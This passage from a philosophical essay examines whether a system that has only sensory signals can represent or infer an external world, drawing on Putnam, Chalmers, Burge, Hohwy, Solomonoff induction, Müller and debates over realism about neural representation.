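Someone could reply that "water" has the same meaning for both men, something like *the clear liquid in lakes that people drink*. But lakes and people aren't signals either, so this reply helps the solipsism objection only if one can also explain "lakes" and "people" in terms of signals alone.

Putnam also imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, where a computer stimulates its nerves exactly as a normal life would. The brain has never had causal contact with trees, so on Putnam's view its word "tree" can't refer to trees. He suggests it might refer instead to trees "in the image", to the electronic impulses that cause the brain's tree experiences, or to the features of the program that produce those impulses. On the last two suggestions, even this brain refers to something beyond its own signals.

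From this Putnam argues that we are not such brains. A common reconstruction is short:

1. If I am a brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. So I am not a brain in a vat.

The usual objection is that I can't rely on the second step until I know which language I am speaking. A brain in a vat could also truly say "My word 'brain' refers to brains", but its sentence would be about bits of a program. Defenders reply that whichever language I speak, I can use its words to say what its words refer to. But the same reasoning counts against the first step. If I am entitled to say that "brain" refers to brains whatever my situation, I should also say so for the case in which I am in a vat. Putnam's own version avoids this problem by relying on what we already believe about brains and language, so it won't persuade someone who doubts all of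 those beliefs. Others object that if the argument worked, we would no longer know what our own words mean, though Ludwig (1992) argues in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that this does not follow.

Another difficulty is that Putnam's argument can't rule out that someone moved my brain to a vat last night. My words would keep their old meanings for a while, so "I have hands" would still be about hands, and it would be false. Thomas Nagel adds that if the argument does succeed, I should restate my doubt as the worry that I lack the concepts to think the truth about what I am.

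These are good objections to Putnam's argument as an answer to the epistemic version, but much weaker objections to it as an answer to the semantic version. The case of the recently moved brain even depends on the brain's word "hands" still meaning hands.

### Beliefs about a computational world

Putnam suggested in passing that the brain's beliefs might be mostly true. Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, defends this conclusion but doesn't think externalism is enough to establish it. One reason is that a causal link to a thing doesn't guarantee reference to it. Chemists once used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off. A real chemical process led them to use the word, but the word didn't refer to that process or to anything else. The other is that Twin Earth arguments don't seem to work for words such as "three", "person" or "cause".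 If a brain in a vat believes it is talking to three philosophers, it is hard to see how the belief could be true merely because "three" and "philosopher" refer to something different in its language.

Chalmers relies instead on the structure that physical words describe. On this view, "mass" means roughly *the property that plays the mass role*. Things that have more of it are harder to accelerate, for example, and feel heavier when we lift them. If T(mass) is everything that the relevant theory says about mass, we can replace it with

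∃φ T(φ)

which says that there is some property φ of which the theory is true. We can do the same for distance and the rest of physics. Chalmers then argues:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. A complete simulation of a world contains the structure that makes that world's positive physical claims true.
3. So if a positive physical claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true for someone who lives in a complete simulation of that world.

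A number in the computer's memory could play the role of mass in such a simulation. It would determine how another part of the memory changed when a simulated force acted, and help cause the experience of lifting something heavy. When a person in the simulation says "This stone has a mass of two kilograms", the sentence is true and is about part of a computer.

Chalmers grants that a simulation of the Empire State Building doesn't weigh 331 million kilograms if we live outside a simulation. "Mass" in our language refers to whatever plays the mass role in our surroundings, and in that case what plays the role isn't a number in a computer. If we do live in a simulation, the building's mass has been computational all along. A simulation would also have features that we don't expect of the physical world, such as a designer who could switch it off, but this wouldn't show that nothing in it has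 mass. We wouldn't draw that conclusion about our own world if we discovered that a god sustained the laws of nature and could end them at any time.

Newman's argument seems to threaten this, because if the structure is purely mathematical, any collection with enough members will have it. Chalmers accepts the point and adds two conditions that aren't purely mathematical. The properties have to be fairly natural, and they have to stand in the right causal relations to each other and to experience. The relation we invented for the teaspoon, the Moon and Napoleon's hat satisfies neither condition. These conditions block Newman's construction only if "cause" has a definite meaning of its own. If it just meant *whatever relation plays the causal role*, Newman's argument would apply again, this time to the causal relation itself.

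So a defender of the solipsism objection should ask how a system that has only signals could come to mean *cause*. It might get the idea from acting, since a system that sends commands and gets changed inputs back has some acquaintance with one thing making a difference to another. David Hume would have replied that the system finds only that certain inputs regularly follow certain commands. But if the system can get the idea of a cause from its own signals, the objection fails even if we accept both premises. The system can then form the description *whatever caused this signal* and use it to refer to something beyond its signals, just as we can talk about the tallest person of the year 1000 without having met them.

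Chalmers's reply has limits. If random events happened to produce a lifetime of orderly experience, no suitable structure would exist outside that experience, and Chalmers grants that the person's physical beliefs would be false. He rules this case out because it explains our experience so badly. He also accepts that a simulation might leave out other people's experiences. Someone who entered a simulation yesterday would be wrong about much of what they now see, though still right that Paris is in France.

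### The fly and the light on the retina

A frog presumably doesn't think in descriptions, so we need another account of why its signal is about a fly rather than the light the fly reflects. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, calls it a basic fact that perceptions represent external objects, not light waves or images on the retina, and argues that even Neander's theory has trouble explaining this.

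The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed an answer in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), based on perceptual constancy. A table looks rectangular as we walk around it, although its image on the retina keeps changing shape. Size constancy is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a frog's retina lies 5 mm behind its lens. The height of an object's image is then 5 mm times the object's height, divided by its distance. The frog's visual system could recover the object's height by multiplying the image's height by an estimate of the distance and dividing by 5 mm.

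| Object | Height | Distance | Height of image | Recovered height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 10 mm | 100 mm | 0.5 mm | 10 mm |
| Same fly, further away | 10 mm | 200 mm | 0.25 mm | 10 mm |
| Bird | 200 mm | 2,000 mm | 0.5 mm | 200 mm |

A cell that responded to images 0.5 mm high would fire for both the nearby fly and the bird, but not for the fly when it was further away. A cell that responded to a recovered height of 10 mm would fire for the fly at both distances and not for the bird. Its firing therefore correlates with the size of the external object, not the size of the image.

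This also allows for error. If something misled the frog into estimating the bird's distance as 100 mm, the frog would infer a height of 10 mm and might snap. The bird could stimulate the eye just as a nearby fly would. Coliva (2012) reports Burge's view that whether a perception is accurate or illusory often depends on which distal cause a given kind of stimulation has on that occasion.

Burge holds that a sensory state represents something if and only if it results from a constancy mechanism, as Adams and Maher explain in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. A frog doesn't have to know a formula or reason with it. Its visual system only has to work in a way that suits the frog's usual surroundings. For example, a visual system doesn't have to allow for tables that constantly change shape, because tables rarely do.

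The main difficulty is that the distance estimate also comes from signals. Suppose the frog judges distance by how it has to focus its lens. The cell's firing then correlates with a condition entirely within the frog's eyes at least as well as it does with the fly's size. This condition is that the image's height multiplied by the distance to which the lens is focused equals 50 square millimetres. Constancy rules out the image as the content, but not this more complicated condition.

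History can help here, as it did with the pattern on the retina, because combining these two quantities helped frogs eat only because it tracked the size of things in the pond. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, combines constancy with teleosemantics in this general way. Burge himself rejects teleosemantics on the grounds that being useful is different from being accurate. A frog that leaps at every shadow may live longer than one that waits to check, even if most shadows are harmless. But teleosemantics can allow for this, since an alarm that is usually false can still be useful if it is true when it matters.

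In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019), Justin Garson objects that the core of Schulte's solution is a narrower version of one Dretske had already offered, and that Schulte gives no reason for narrowing it. Dretske proposed that a state can be about a distant thing if the animal can detect that thing in several ways, so that no single kind of stimulation always comes between the thing and the state. A rat might find the same piece of cheese by sight or by smell, for instance, without any constancy mechanism. Schulte defends his solution in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), but Garson's point seems fair. Constancy matters here because it makes different stimulations with the same outside cause produce the same signal, and other mechanisms may do that too.

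Adams and Maher make a more basic criticism. Burge denies that a simple sensory response represents anything, but they argue that a constancy mechanism also just produces a response, though to a wider range of stimulation. They don't think this difference is large enough to turn a response into a representation. Burge's definition of a constancy doesn't settle the matter because it already uses the notion of representing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity* quotes it as a capacity "systematically to represent" something as the same while the stimulation varies. Burge could reply that he never meant to define representation in other terms, since he treats it as a basic notion in psychology. But then we can use constancy to identify which states represent distal things without being able to explain what makes them represent anything.

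### A world of sounds

Perceiving a fly is different from thinking that the fly exists when nobody perceives it. In *Individuals* (1959), the philosopher P. F. Strawson imagined a being that experiences only sounds, to explore what the ability to think this way requires. He thought hearing alone would give this being no idea of space, and so no idea of where an unheard sound could be.

He therefore added a "master-sound", a continuous tone that gradually rises and falls in pitch and serves as a partial substitute for space. Suppose the being hears a ten-minute tune whenever the tone is at a certain pitch. Two minutes into the tune, the tone rises, and the tune fades as another grows louder. Three minutes later the tone returns to its old pitch, and the being hears the first tune again from the five-minute point. It would be natural to say that the first tune went on playing at its own "place"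 while the being was somewhere else. If the tune had resumed from the two-minute point, there would be less reason to say this.

Gareth Evans objected in *Things Without the Mind* (1980) that such patterns aren't enough for the being to think of the tune as existing unheard. The being could treat them as merely a rule about which sounds follow which. It would also need some idea of why it hears the tune when it does, namely that the tune is playing and the being is in the right position to hear it. The same objection would apply to the simulated agent that learned to move through a world of notes. The agent could convert old positions into new ones, but nothing in its list of paired positions amounts to the thought that a note is still there.

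Burge thinks philosophers in this tradition ask too much of perception. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* describes his target as the view that an individual can represent objective things only if it also represents the conditions that make this possible. A frog with size constancy can represent the size of a fly without any idea of unperceived flies. This seems right about perception, but it leaves Strawson's question about thought unanswered. A rat may fall in between. If its brain uses the place-cell sequences that run ahead to a food well, the rat represents a place it can't currently see. But to wonder whether the food is really there, it would also have to think of the food as something that could explain what it finds when it arrives.

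## Whether a world beyond the signals can be inferred

Even if a frog's signals can be about flies, a thinker much cleverer than a frog might have no good reason to believe that flies exist. The epistemic version of the solipsism objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different sources could produce any given record of inputs.
2. So no record can settle which source produced it.
3. A system has nothing to go on except its record.
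4. So it can't be justified in believing in flies, or in any world beyond its signals.

The first premise, which philosophers call underdetermination, is true. A pond, a computer simulating a pond and a demon imitating one could all send the same spikes down an optic nerve. The problem is the word "settle". If it means "prove", the second step follows from the first, but the fourth doesn't follow from the second and third, because we can have good reason to believe things we can't prove. The fourth step requires the stronger claim that no record can make one source more probable than another.

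Bayes' theorem shows when that claim holds. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and a record r,

P(H₁ | r) / P(H₂ | r) = [ P(H₁) / P(H₂) ] × [ P(r | H₁) / P(r | H₂) ]

Suppose a system has received 20 signals that alternate perfectly between 0 and 1. If the source always alternates, starting with 0, the probability of this sequence is 1. If the source is random, the probability is about one in a million. A system that initially rated the random source 1,000 times more probable should now rate the alternating one about 1,000 times more probable, though the signals don't prove that the source alternates.

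For the pond and the demon, however, the last fraction is exactly 1, because the demon sends the same signals the pond would have sent. The record therefore doesn't change the odds, and any reason to prefer the pond must come from the odds we start with.

### A predicting brain behind a boundary

In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy argues that an influential theory of the brain leads to scepticism. According to the theory, everything the brain does reduces the difference between the input it predicts and the input it gets. The brain can compare these two, but it can't compare its model with the world.

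Hohwy gives the example of someone who sees a footprint in the snow and concludes that a burglar is nearby. The burglar explains the footprint, and the footprint is the evidence for the burglar. This circularity is harmless until someone suggests that hoaxers made the print. We would then need separate evidence, because the belief in the burglar rests on the footprint. For a brain's entire input there is no separate evidence, because we would have to get outside our own brains to obtain it. Hohwy calls this limit an "evidentiary boundary".

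In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017), Hohwy describes the boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. If we know the state of the blanket, facts beyond it don't help us predict what happens inside. Hohwy concludes that no perceptual belief is justified, because the evidence can't exclude the demon.

That conclusion assumes that evidence can't support one explanation unless it excludes the others. But Hohwy also describes the brain's activity as inference to the best explanation, which hardly ever excludes every rival. States inside a Markov blanket can still carry information about the world outside it. If we already know the state of a frog's optic nerve, learning whether there is a fly may tell us nothing more about a cell further in, but the cell can still carry 0.53 bits of information about whether a fly is there.

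Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that a living thing has many nested boundaries, and that they can move. In one experiment, Botox that stiffened people's faces slowed their reading of emotional sentences. If the face plays a part in understanding such sentences, a boundary drawn around the brain alone may leave out part of the process. In *Busting out*, Clark had already rejected the inference from a predictive brain to a mind confined to the skull. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that people confuse a formal tool for making inferences with a physical boundary of the agent, and that arguments like Hohwy's rely mostly on extra premises.

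These are good objections to the claim that the mind ends at the skull, but they don't answer the sceptic. However far out we draw the boundary, a demon could be producing the signals that cross it. Hohwy reports that Clark thinks scepticism would probably survive on an embodied view of the mind too, and that Clark calls scepticism a red herring in the debate about where the mind ends.

### The best explanation and its copy

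The traditional reply to the sceptic is that a world of lasting objects best explains our inputs. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell gave the example of a cat that appears in one corner of a room and later in another, and is hungry by then. If the cat exists when nobody is looking, it walked across the room and grew hungry in the usual way. But if it consists only of someone's experiences, it didn't exist between the two appearances, and it is odd that it grew hungry in the meantime.

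But the sceptic can copy this explanation. Suppose a computer produces our experiences, and its memory has an entry that records the cat's position and hunger even when we experience no cat. This hypothesis explains the cat's return just as Russell's does.

Jonathan Vogel argued that a computer copy of the world would be more complicated than the world itself. Two solid cats can't occupy the same place at once, and we need no special law to explain why. But two entries in a computer's memory can contain the same coordinates, so the computer needs an extra rule to prevent this. Laurence BonJour similarly argued that if a demon or computer uses a description of an ordinary world to work out what signals to send us, the explanation includes everything in that description plus something that reads it and acts on it.

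The sceptic could respond by making the copy complete, so that its entries for cats have all the causal relations that real cats have. But Chalmers's argument about simulations would then apply, and our beliefs about cats would be true beliefs about parts of a computer. To threaten those beliefs, the sceptic needs a source similar enough to the ordinary world to produce the same inputs, but different enough to make the beliefs false. Vogel's argument suggests that these differences will usually make the source more complicated than the ordinary world.

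### The lonely being

In *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, Helton (2021) argues that solipsism is harder to refute than it looks. Helton's solipsist doubts only that we know other minds exist. In the "lonely being" scenario, your body and the physical world are much as you think they are, but everyone else is a mindless hologram, made by a superintelligent AI, that you can touch and smell as well as see. If you knew that other people have minds, you could work out that you aren't in this scenario, so if you don't know that you aren't in it, you don't know that they have minds.

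Behaving exactly like a person doesn't guarantee having a mind, because a program could in principle hold a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list, without thinking at all. Comparing other people's brains with yours wouldn't help either, since the holograms could seem to have whatever brains you expected.

One objection to solipsism is that other people's minds best explain their behaviour. Helton answers that some philosophers and physicists take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, and that similar reasons support the lonely being. For example, an AI built to respect human rights might refuse to create billions of minds that could suffer, but accept a few for research. Helton claims only that none of these replies obviously refutes solipsism. If solipsism were true, we would also lose a wide range of other knowledge, including at least some of what we know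 about politics, religion and art. Helton thinks this is enough to make it a form of scepticism about the external world.

The argument is about knowledge, though, and someone could have excellent reason to believe that other people have minds without knowing that they do. The reasons for taking the scenario seriously also come largely from other people, who told us what computers can do and what researchers might want. Someone who came to believe that those people were holograms would have to reconsider those reasons.

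### Measuring simplicity in bits

So far, "simpler" has been a matter of judgement. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to make it exact. Treat each hypothesis about the inputs as a computer program that outputs them, and give a program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long the weight

2^(−ℓ(*p*))

A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, explains that adding the weights of all the programs that produce a record gives the record's algorithmic probability. Short programs contribute most to this sum.

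Suppose a system has received a million bits of input. Several programs could produce it. The first uses 2,000 bits to state a law of nature that generates a whole world, and 500 bits to locate the observer in that world, which determines which of the world's states are the inputs. A second program adds 40 bits to the first to make the law stop working tomorrow. A third adds 300 bits to the first to simulate a demon who reads the results and passes them on. A fourth lists the million bits.

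| Program | Length in bits | Weight compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Law and location | 2,500 | 1 |
| Law that stops tomorrow | 2,540 | about 1 in 10¹² |
| Law and demon | 2,800 | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |
| List of the inputs | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10³⁰⁰'²⁷⁷ |

All four reproduce the record perfectly, so we can't use the record to choose between them, but their weights differ enormously. If half of the input bits were random noise, the first program would need about 500,000 more bits to list them, but would still be almost 500,000 bits shorter than the full list.

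Although a program's length depends on the programming language, changing languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. A 10,000-bit translator would hardly affect the comparison with the list, but it could reverse the order of the first three programs, so the precise odds against the demon are less certain than they appear in the table.

A sceptic can also ask why shorter programs should get more weight. Part of the answer is that there are infinitely many programs, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Any assignment of probabilities must therefore give nearly all very long programs almost nothing. But this doesn't show that a particular 2,500-bit program must get more weight than a particular 2,540-bit one, so Solomonoff's rule is still a substantive assumption.

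There is also a theorem in its favour. If some computable process produces the inputs, the predictions of Solomonoff induction almost certainly approach the true probabilities as the record grows. A system that had seen a long run of 1s, for example, would give an ever smaller probability to seeing a 0 next. But the theorem holds whether the process is a pond or a demon. It gives us a reason to trust the predictions, not a reason to believe in ponds. (Nobody can calculate the weights exactly in general, so the rule is more a standard for inference than a practical method.)

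### What the shortest program leaves open

The 2,500-bit program compresses the inputs, but nothing in it marks some variables as flies and others as mere steps in a calculation. A solipsist could use the program to make all the same predictions and still believe that only the inputs are real.

*Solomonoff's solipsism*, a post on an online forum, goes further and claims that Solomonoff induction gives solipsism a probability of 1. It argues that every hypothesis is a one-dimensional sequence of states, each with exactly one successor, and so cannot include anyone else. A commenter replied that this confuses a model with its predictions. A model could contain the laws of a universe, 13.7 billion years of history and an observer with particular senses, yet predict only a 90% probability that the next bit is 0.

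The author later restricted the claim to deterministic computation. This seems to be the wrong fix because, as the commenter pointed out, deterministic and nondeterministic machines can compute the same functions. The important point is that a program can have a rich internal structure even if it outputs a single line of bits. Another commenter guessed that a model of a universe plus a "you are here" marker would be close to the shortest program for inputs like ours.

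One objection in the discussion still holds, which is that the larger reality is an addition to Solomonoff's theory. The theory ranks programs by length but doesn't specify what they describe. The solipsist can therefore coherently say that the inputs just follow the rule, much as a physicist might say that matter just follows its laws. But most of the program calculates things that never appear in the inputs, such as what the fly does behind a leaf, and a rule that mentioned only inputs would presumably be much longer. So the solipsist has to use the structure of a world to state the rule, while denying that anything has that structure. I think this is a good reason to prefer the view that a world exists beyond the inputs, though the reason doesn't come from Solomonoff's weights.

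### From a world to an observer's data

A description of a universe doesn't predict anyone's inputs until we specify which parts of the universe produce them and how. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger calls this specification a bridge hypothesis. The 500 bits in the example encode one.

Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that sees a sequence of colours, cyan, yellow and magenta, in groups of four. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, and that each group shows the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right. The tiles are black, white or grey. Two hypotheses fit what Cai has seen:

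| | Bridge | Law for the tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | grey and white neighbours swap, with several further rules and exceptions |
| Hypothesis B | the same, except that grey tiles above Cai look cyan | grey and white neighbours swap, and nothing else changes |

A has the simpler bridge, and B has the simpler physics. They predict different colours later, so more evidence could decide between them, but for now Cai has to weigh one kind of simplicity against the other.

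We can't give all the weight to either kind of simplicity. If the bridge could be as complicated as we liked, we could suppose that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of its atoms to some complex experience. If we insisted on the simplest possible bridge, we would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like our own mental states, which is close to solipsism.

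Counting the bits in the law and the bridge together avoids the first problem, because an apricot with a million-bit bridge then does no better than a list of the inputs. It also helps with Putnam's rock, whose mapping to a program was really a list of states. But the total doesn't determine where the law ends and the bridge begins, and we might be able to divide the same program in more than one place.

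More broadly, Bensinger worries that leading models of induction don't let a reasoner treat its own computations as part of the world. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner is uncomputable, so it can't appear in any of the computable worlds it considers. One commenter on the forum post remarked that a reasoner that can't model itself is almost the opposite of a solipsist.

### Starting from observations

In his algorithmic idealism, Müller takes observations as basic and tries to recover the world from them. He starts with "self states", patterns that roughly correspond to everything in an observer at one moment. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of bits, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1 to it. Solomonoff induction gives the probability of each possible next bit. Solomonoff meant these probabilities as a guide to what to expect, but Müller treats them as the actual chances of what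 will happen to the observer.

Müller proved that, for any computable process μ that could generate the bits, the chances of your next observations will approach those that μ gives with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of μ's shortest program. Things then happen to you as if you lived in a world governed by μ. A world whose program is 10 bits shorter gets a minimum probability 1,024 times as high, so the theory favours simple laws.

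These are only minimum probabilities, though, and for our 2,500-bit world the minimum is 2^(−2,500). The theorem shows that a lawful world can emerge, with higher minimums for simpler worlds, but this bound alone doesn't make it likely that an observer will find any particular one.

Müller denies that the theory is solipsistic. Suppose your apparent world contains a friend, Bob, whose brain encodes a self state. The laws of your world give probabilities for how his brain will change, and the theory separately gives probabilities for what Bob will observe. If Bob's self state contains enough information about your world, the two sets of probabilities will nearly agree, and in that sense you and Bob share a world.

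The agreement can fail, as in Müller's example of someone who runs a simulated world and places a giant pink rabbit beside the house of an inhabitant, Charlie. The figure on the screen will probably look surprised. But Charlie's self state hasn't changed, so the theory predicts that Charlie will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. The simplest version of the theory also implies that observers never forget anything, which Müller accepts is unrealistic and is trying to fix.

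Algorithmic idealism and ordinary physics predict nearly the same observations in ordinary circumstances, so our records so far give us little reason to prefer either. Algorithmic idealism is a more interesting rival than the demon because it doesn't add a deceiver to an otherwise ordinary world. But Müller's argument that observers share a world still relies on the world's laws to describe how Bob changes. It treats the world as derived and approximate, but doesn't show that we can do without it.

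### Whether acting adds evidence

Hohwy discusses an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer is confined to a room with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set of the same birds' shadows on another. Reichenbach argued that the matching movements of the two sets are evidence of a common cause beyond the walls. Elliott Sober objected that this argument assumes a common cause is more probable than a coincidence.

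Sober suggested that the observer could get some evidence for a common cause by acting. If the observer could hold one shadow still while its partner kept moving, that would show that the first doesn't cause the second. Watching the shadows would be unlikely to provide this evidence. But the common cause could still be on the observer's side of the walls, such as an earlier intention.

A system that can act can also test whether the source of its input responds to its movements, which a passive system can't do. Suppose the system tosses a coin to choose left or right before each of 20 movements, and its input always shifts in the chosen direction. A recording made in advance would have about one chance in a million of matching all 20 choices, so this result would be strong evidence against a source that doesn't respond.

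However, a demon that receives the system's commands would pass it, and Hohwy argues that no action can make such a demon less probable. But to keep up the deception, the demon has to respond to every command as the world would, so the system's actions partly control what the demon does. A system that predicts the results well must therefore be right about some of the causal structure of its source, whether that source is a pond or a demon. Like the simulated rat's head, it can learn how its inputs depend on its movements without learning what produces those inputs. Hohwy thinks a purely passive system would be more likely to form a false model.

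This is less bleak than Hohwy's claim that perceptual beliefs have no justification. It also fits Chalmers's view that beliefs about the physical world are largely about structure. If he is right, many of the system's beliefs could be justified even if it never rules out the demon.

### Representing without inferring

The first and third steps of the sceptical argument are correct, since many sources could produce the same record and a system has no separate access to any of them. The second is correct only if "settle" means "prove". The fourth follows only if justified belief requires proof, or if we have no right to prefer simpler explanations before seeing the evidence. The serious possibility is that we have no such right, and neither Solomonoff's theorem nor success in action rules it out.

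But a system can represent a world without having an answer to the sceptic. On the functional accounts, a frog's signal means *fly* or *frog food* because of what past signals helped frogs to do, and frogs didn't have to consider whether an external world exists. Clark similarly points out that a single-celled organism can follow a chemical gradient by reacting to what it detects, without predicting its input from a stored model. Whether its states represent anything depends on their use and function, not on whether it makes inferences.

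Even if Hohwy is right that perception is a kind of inference, a frog would infer that there is a fly, not that there is an external world. Inferring an external world also depends on representation, because a thinker who compares the pond with the demon as explanations of its signals must already be able to represent both.

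## Whether representation is a fact about a system or a way of describing it

Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's signal means *fly* or *small dark moving thing*, but most assume it means something whether or not anyone says so. Yet a biologist who had recorded every cell between the frog's eye and its tongue could predict each snap without mentioning meaning. Perhaps there is no further fact about what the signal represents, and "represents" is just a convenient word for people who study frogs.

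### What the wiring leaves out

Realists think that what a signal represents is a further fact about a system, beyond its wiring, because content explains why behavior succeeds or fails. When a frog snaps at a fly and then at a pellet, the same cell fires and the same muscles move. The wiring explains both snaps, but not why only one fed the frog. To explain that, we have to mention whether the signal matches what is in front of the frog. This explanation also covers frogs with slightly different wiring. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) defends a realist view of this kind for some areas of brain research.

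Other realists, such as Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini, argue that neuroscientists have settled the matter by observing and manipulating representations. But when researchers make a mouse lick by activating its place cells, they show that the cells exist and have effects, which nobody denied. Richmond, responding to them in *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, compares this to stubbing your toe on a tree, which proves that the tree is there but not that all trees share some property that makes them trees.

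A critic could also accept the explanation of the frog's success but point out that it involves only a cell, an object and what frogs have eaten in the past. A realist with a functional account of content can reply that content consists in such facts. This is a good reply, but it makes realism a more modest claim than it seemed, since the critic might accept all the facts and object only to the word "representation".

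### Patterns that appear from a stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between realism and its denial. We can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and acting sensibly on them. Dennett called the last the intentional stance. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark*, we adopt it because it works, and Dennett sometimes extends it even to a thermostat.

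In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that what we see from this stance is as real as any other pattern in data. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. Suppose we record 1,000 runs in which a rat turns left or right. Listing the turns takes 1,000 bits. If the rat goes to wherever it last found food on 950 runs, we can instead state that rule and list the 50 exceptions, and the list takes only about 280 bits. Someone who could predict every twitch of the rat's muscles but never noticed the rule would have missed a real pattern in its behavior.

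Two summaries can also fit about equally well, with different exceptions, and Dennett accepted that there may then be no fact about which is right. (Virgo and colleagues' theorem about regulators is similar, since the beliefs it attributes belong partly to the observer.)

However, different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of behaviour. The robot with a lookup table and the robot with a stored estimate place the same bets, so from this stance both believe that the lever pays 30% of the time. A defender of Dennett could extend the data to include what each robot does after someone alters its memory. If someone changed the stored estimate to 60%, "it now believes that the lever pays 60% of the time" would summarise that robot's new bets. The same description wouldn't fit the other robot's bets after a change to one entry in its table. The extension seems sensible, though it brings Dennett's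 view closer to realism.

### A real computation and a useful gloss

Egan thinks that the vehicles and the computation are real but that content is a gloss. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan claims that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between it and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always have practical reasons for attributing content.

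The frog's size constancy illustrates the second claim. Its visual system multiplies the height of an image by an estimate of distance. A warehouse camera could do the same multiplication, but we would say it represented the height of boxes, not flies.

In a podcast discussion transcribed in *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Egan explained why scientists use the gloss. They want to explain how a frog manages to catch flies, and talk of content connects a purely causal story to that success. It also singles out the fly from the other causes of the frog's snap, such as the light and the retina. The science of digestion needs no such gloss, because nobody expects a stomach to respond rationally to its input. Machery replied that some neuroscientists assess accuracy in more detail. When modeling a visual illusion, for example, they may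 assess whether a particular processing step is accurate, not just whether the animal gets its fly.

Richmond describes the most persistent objection to Egan's view, that it collapses into one of its rivals. If only the theorist's convenience constrains the gloss, the brain has no content in any interesting sense. If facts about the brain and the world constrain it, a realist can use those facts to define content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, also see a tension between realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content. One reason is that researchers often decide which patterns of firing count as the same vehicle by checking what those patterns correlate with in the world.

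Egan could reply that the facts limit which glosses are possible but don't determine a single one. Nobody would gloss the frog's signal as *pond temperature*, because the signal doesn't depend on temperature. But both *small dark moving thing* and *frog food* are consistent with the facts, and the choice between them depends on what we want to explain. This reply fits the long stalemate over the frog rather well, but it fits less well with a rat that changes its map after finding no food, since the rat corrects the map without a theorist interpreting it.

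### Minds without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that covariation is not content, because nothing about it is true or false. They don't think a history of selection adds truth or falsity either. Selection can explain why frogs snap at flies, but it required only that snapping fed enough frogs. They conclude that basic minds, such as a frog's, have no content, and that content came only with language and shared practices. In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, they argue that views like Egan's help their case, because if talk of content is only convenient labelling, there is little reason to posit content.

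One might object that Hutto and Myin demand too much, because they expect a state with content to be true or false in the way a sentence is. Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, agrees that reference and truth conditions fit most thinking badly, but drops that requirement and keeps representation. On Pesonen's account, a mental model represents a situation if it supports inferences that are good enough for some purpose, even if it distorts the situation. Hutto and Myin could reply that this account works for people who reason with models, but that nobody has shown that a frog reasons.

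They disagree with Millikan only about whether the signal that makes a frog snap at a pellet is false. Both sides can accept that frogs respond to flies because flies fed their ancestors, and that snapping at a pellet is a failure.

### What the talk does for science

Richmond proposes asking what talk of representation helps scientists do, instead of what representation is. If you found a computer on a beach and wanted to know how it worked, you would probably call some voltages 1s and 0s and some circuits AND-gates, because you could then use logic as a model of what causes what inside the machine. Similarly, a neuroscientist who thinks of a rat's cells as standing for places can use the distances and directions in the maze to model what happens in the rat's brain. Richmond therefore says that the environment models the brain, reversing the usual claim. When researchers call something a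 misrepresentation, they mark it as a departure from the model, often one they can ignore, much as mineralogists call some crystals imperfect.

Richmond calls this approach methodological nominalism and denies that it is anti-realist. An ecologist can be right that fish declined because there were fewer trees, even though biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree".

Neuroscientists argue about what brain activity represents, which suggests they think there is a fact to find. In one of Richmond's examples, they disagree about whether certain cells represent where an animal is or which way it intends to turn. Richmond instead treats this as a dispute about which model is better. The activity correlates with the intended turn only because animals tend to move to one side before turning, so the model in which the cells represent location is better.

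This is a convincing account of much scientific practice. It leaves open whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because that presumably doesn't depend on whether a neuroscientist would exclude the case from a model. Richmond could fairly reply that the approach is about explanations in neuroscience and was never meant to settle that question.

### Three levels of representation

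Baker and colleagues accept that researchers use the word in several ways and sort these into three levels.

| Level | What a state has to do | What researchers can ask | What the level hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | depend on something | how much information a brain area or layer keeps | errors, and which of many correlated things is the content |
| Usable | carry information relevant to a goal, in a readable format | where the information becomes easy to read, and how a system might plan | whether anything reads it |
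| Used | affect later processing or behaviour | which states cause a success or a mistake | states that will matter only after more learning, and often the exact content |

The same system can get opposite answers at the levels of information and usability. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but in a form that is hard to read. Later stages of vision can't add to that information and may lose some of it, but they make the object's identity easy to read.

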